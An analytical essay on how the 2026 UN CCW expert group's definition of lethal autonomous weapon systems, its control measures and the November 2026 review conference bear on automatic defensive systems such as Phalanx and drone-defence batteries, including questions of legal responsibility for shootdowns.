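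Criminal law leaves the largest gap in responsibility, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. The gap exists even without automation, as no court convicted anyone for shooting down Iran Air 655, although a person chose to fire. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed claims by victims' relatives against both the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. Suing the developer is therefore not a reliable substitute for holding the crew to account.

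A state can be responsible for a shootdown even if nobody identifies a guilty individual. In 1996, eight years after it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The government thus answered for the shootdown financially, but it did not admit liability.

Courts can also hold individuals responsible for a weapon they did not fire. The Dutch court in the Flight 17 case held three men responsible for their part in deploying the launcher, without knowing who fired it. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten people over Flight 752, including the commander of the missile vehicle, although many relatives rejected the trial as inadequate. Neither case involved a proven automatic launch.

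People can still be held responsible for errors involving automation, but automation can make it much harder to establish who should be. In the Tornado case, for example, the British inquiry identified the software's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles as a cause, but it is harder to identify who should have corrected them. A battery's owner could reduce this difficulty by recording who chose each firing rule, asset value and software version, what evidence they had and when they last reviewed the choice. Those people would then know beforehand which decisions they might have to defend.

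## Whether an international instrument would cover defensive systems

Under national rules, each government decides how much automatic defence to allow. For more than a decade, states have also discussed common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists earlier proposals ranging from a binding treaty to no new legal measures.

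Between 2024 and 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met formally for 30 days to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, says the group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. AFP's story in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates the agreement to Saturday, perhaps because he had asked delegates to "stop the clock" on Friday evening so that they could finish. The report creates no legal duties, but anyone who drafts an instrument will probably start from its definition of LAWS.

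### What the definition covers

The definition, in paragraph 25 of the report, grew out of a draft that in den Bosch had been revising since 2024. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has a main sentence and three qualifications:

- Main sentence: a LAWS combines one or more weapons with technological components, and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.
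- (a) A system still counts as a LAWS if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.
- (b) It still counts if its users kill nobody with it, for example because they only destroy objects.
- (c) States may change the definition later, and may exclude certain types of system.

Under the definition's main sentence, a ship's radar, computer and gun count as one system, wherever they are on the ship. Qualification (a) keeps a weapon within the definition even if its use was authorised in advance. For example, a captain who switches a gun to automatic has set its parameters, but the gun still selects which missiles to shoot at. Without qualification (b), a navy could argue that a gun used only against missiles is not lethal.

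By September the main sentence referred to what a system "is capable of" doing. According to the United Nations' unofficial speech-recognition transcript, in den Bosch told delegates shortly before the group adopted the paragraph that, as the group had understood those words, neither a system's intended purpose nor its main function affects whether the definition covers it. No delegation objected in the open session. Some states had proposed wording based on purpose or function, but the group had not adopted it.

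This understanding matters a great deal for active defence because a definition based on function could have excluded Phalanx, whose primary function is to protect a ship, and nearly every other close-in gun. A test of capability covers Phalanx because its automatic mode can find, choose and fire at a target by itself. Removing that mode would change the gun's capability, but promising never to use it would not.

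Some states had wanted narrower wording. Israel preferred components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage over components that "can" do so, because the first wording tied them more clearly to the functions that characterise the system (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 1 September). Ireland had warned a day earlier that adding "designed to" would create a loophole (United Nations, 2026). The Russian close-in gun illustrates Ireland's concern, because its exporter also advertises it for use against troops on shore. A state could describe the gun as designed for defence and then use it against those troops.

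States also argued about the word "lethal". An earlier draft defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In the final week, South Korea, Israel and Greece supported adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, while Belgium and Denmark feared that this would exclude some weapons. Several states suggested "with force" as a compromise. Under In den Bosch's recorded understanding, "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, so the choice matters less for guns and missiles. A Phalanx shell can kill a person even if the crew only fire at missiles. The choice could matter more for a launcher that catches small drones in nets.

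### Targets that a person has chosen

The September definition, unlike the December text, excludes a system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". This exclusion is very close to existing American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes the Pentagon's description of semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

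The exclusion depends on how people use a weapon, whereas the rest of the definition depends on what the weapon can do. The United States explained the reasoning in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) using the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find tanks for itself.

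In den Bosch gave "a particular formation that the personnel identified" as an example of a specific group. A category of targets does not qualify if the system itself chooses among them.

| Use | In the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gun left on automatic overnight against fast, low objects | Yes | The captain chose a category, and the gun picks each target |
| A battery that fires at whatever its classifier labels a drone | Yes | "Drone" is a category |
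| An interceptor drone that guides itself to a target its operator selected | No | A person chose the specific target |
| A battery that engages ten drones after an officer approves that formation | Probably not | A person identified the group |
| A Phalanx in manual mode | Unclear | The computer picks the target and a person approves it |

It is unclear whether the definition covers Phalanx in manual mode, because approving a target that a computer has picked may or may not count as determining the target. If approval counts, a crew could take the gun out of the definition by pressing a button each time the computer recommends firing, even if nobody has time to check the recommendation. Roff and Moyes would not regard pressing the button under those conditions as control.

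Group approval raises a similar problem. Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", which the ICRC had suggested. Bangladesh explained that this phrase would require a human to determine each target in the group. Under the wording that was kept, an officer could approve a formation of ten drones without examining each one. Even if one of the drones were harmless, the battery that fired at the formation would probably still fall outside the definition.

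Norway read the exclusion narrowly, as covering "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" but not three separate targets in different parts of the battlefield. On this reading, an officer could not treat 60 drones arriving from several directions as one group. The reading fits in den Bosch's example, but it is one state's interpretation.

The group also disagreed about how long a person's choice of target stays valid. Ireland and Brazil argued that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. Drones flying at 50 metres per second take ten minutes to cover 30 km, and a friendly aircraft could join them in that time after a crew has identified them. In den Bosch had proposed that people should also determine the moment of engagement. Britain preferred the word "circumstances" and the United States preferred "timing". Israel opposed any such condition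 because it believed a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China objected that some weapons since the First World War have been triggered passively, so an operator cannot know the exact moment beforehand. It feared that the condition would cause many non-autonomous weapons to be classed as LAWS. The understanding that in den Bosch later read out contains no time limit.

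### What the control measures would require

The December text prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) only if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. For other LAWS, it lists five measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. The group revised these measures before adopting them as paragraph 36.

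| Measure in the December 2025 text | Gun on the open sea | Battery over a city |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations | The captain can do this at dusk | The commander also needs to know the airport's traffic |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Fast, low objects within two kilometres, for one night | A limit that also takes in airliners is too loose |
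| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | A fixed firing rule complies | The classifier complies if engineers retrain it between raids, but probably not if it learns during one |
| Timely deactivation, or a way to self-destruct or shut itself down | A sailor has 5 to 16 seconds before the first shot | One operator cannot check half of the drones |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Easy to meet | Hard to meet near the runway |

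None of these measures requires a person to approve a shot, or even to watch the gun. They mostly follow the approach of exercising control through limits set beforehand. The fourth measure comes closest to a veto, but the words "and/or" in the December text let a state choose an automatic mechanism instead, perhaps just a timer that switches the gun off at dawn.

A limit on the number of engagements suits offensive weapons better than defensive ones. If a captain allows a gun eight engagements and ten missiles arrive, the gun will not fire at the last two. A Phalanx gun is already limited by its magazine, which holds enough ammunition for about ten two-second bursts. A more sensible rule for defence would alert an officer after eight engagements and let the gun keep firing.

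Turkey said it interprets paragraph 36(d), which appears to be the measure on mission parameters, as permitting autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also said that references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Turkey's reading fits the December wording, which prohibits a system from changing its own limits but allows it to act within them. Software that reassigns interceptors after each result would comply as long as the formula, values and firing zone stay the same. But the reading does not restrict how broad the authorised parameters may be. A human could authorise a system to fire at anything flying low and slowly for the next 30 days, and only the limits on targets, area and duration would protect against such an order. Turkey's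 statement does not bind other states, although governments with automatic defences may interpret the text the same way.

In comments on a later draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) described the same measure more strictly, welcoming assurances that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. The December text barred only significant changes. According to the United Nations (2026), in den Bosch said on 3 September that he was using "material" throughout the draft because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is hardly more precise. For example, it is unclear whether the change is material if a battery widens the radius of its own firing zone from 20 km to 21 km, a 5% increase that enlarges the area by about 10% and might take in an approach path.

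### What the group weakened or dropped

The clearest loss since December is a paragraph directing states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used in compliance with IHL. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand, Cuba, the Philippines and Chile regretted the deletion (United Nations, 2026). For air defence, the paragraph would have mattered most to exporters, since a manufacturer may sell a battery to a state that cannot keep civil aircraft out of its firing zone.

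The wording on control also changed. The December text, which already lacked the phrase "meaningful human control", referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Turkey's statement in September referred to "control and human judgment", which makes it less clear that a human must exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both words. The difference could matter for an unattended gun, because its owner might claim that an automatic cut-off provides the control and the captain's decision at dusk provides the judgement.

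Chile also regretted that the draft no longer gave explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability. A gun with a fixed speed limit would have easily met a requirement to explain decisions, but a battery with a learned classifier would have struggled to meet it. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

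The exclusion for targets that a person has chosen probably affects active defence more than any of these deletions. The clause on manufacture covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and few air defences fit that description. The exclusion can remove a whole engagement from the definition, including one that an officer approved as part of a large group.

### The Red Cross proposal and missile defence

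The ICRC (2026) wants an instrument to distinguish between autonomous weapons by what they target. It proposed adding to the group's text a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and a rule restricting all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It also asked states not to narrow paragraph 25, which it regards as the foundation for all the later provisions.

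Most missile defence would comply with both rules, because an incoming missile, rocket or shell is a military objective by nature and has nobody inside it. Phalanx could fire at an anti-ship missile, Iron Dome at a rocket and Trophy at a grenade, as long as they also met the general limits. The proposal would therefore not prohibit these weapons, which even many campaigners accept.

Crewed aircraft are a harder case. An enemy bomber is a military objective by nature, so the second rule permits automatic fire at it. Whether the ban also applies depends on the word "directly". A battery that recognises an aircraft by its speed and radar echo arguably targets a machine, even though the pilot may die. If that counts as targeting humans, operators would have to stop using Phalanx's automatic mode against high-speed aircraft, and long-range batteries would need a person's approval to fire at each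 crewed target.

The first reading fits the wording better. There is also a practical reason to treat a bomber differently from a soldier on foot. A sensor can easily miss that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, whereas a bomber remains a military object. But people who think a machine should never choose to kill see no moral difference between killing the soldier and killing the bomber's crew.

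The proposal would also do little about misidentification. Patriot's software classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003, so a battery restricted to missiles could have fired at it while appearing to follow the rule. The ICRC's rule depends on the system's ability to recognise permitted targets, which is a reason to combine it with a tested error rate and a limit on where the battery may fire automatically.

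A Shahed drone is built as a weapon, so it is a military objective by nature. A commercial quadcopter carrying a grenade is a military objective because of how it is used, although one could argue that fitting the grenade turns it into a weapon. An unarmed quadcopter of the same model can look the same on radar and may belong to a journalist or a farmer. On a strict reading of the ICRC's rule, a person would have to decide whether to fire at quadcopters, while the battery could fire automatically at Shaheds.

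This division of labour could work in some raids. Suppose 60 drones arrive in five minutes, 40 of them Shaheds and 20 quadcopters, and an operator needs 10 seconds for each decision. The operator could decide on all the quadcopters in 200 of the 300 seconds available. If the numbers were reversed, 40 quadcopters would take 400 seconds, so about ten would get through without a decision. The battery would also have to tell the two types apart, perhaps by speed, since small quadcopters are usually much slower.

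Navies that reserve automatic fire for missiles and fast aircraft, as the US Navy's older fact file describes for Phalanx, could accept the ICRC's rule with little change, but armies that want automatic fire against cheap commercial drones would have to give up more.

### Where states stood in November

The CCW's parties took up the group's report at a review conference that began on 16 November 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, including 66 parties to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some systems and regulate others.

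Support was broader outside the convention. In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since the CCW has 128 parties, at least 35 of those states had no say in the conference's decision. Calling for an instrument is a weaker commitment than calling for a binding one.

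Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations. China took a more accommodating tone, welcoming the group's report and hoping for a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus.

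The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop the instrument and will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The agreement creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out.

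Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, because the parties had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but a state that opposes binding rules gave up very little by agreeing to this mandate.

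The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Under the September definition, a ship's automatic gun would almost certainly be regulated rather than prohibited. States that operate such guns may still seek an exemption, which qualification (c) of the December text expressly allowed. The American exemption for supervised local defence against equipment would be an obvious model. Any new exemption would have to cover a particular use of the gun, because exempting a whole type of weapon would bring back the purpose test that the group declined to adopt.
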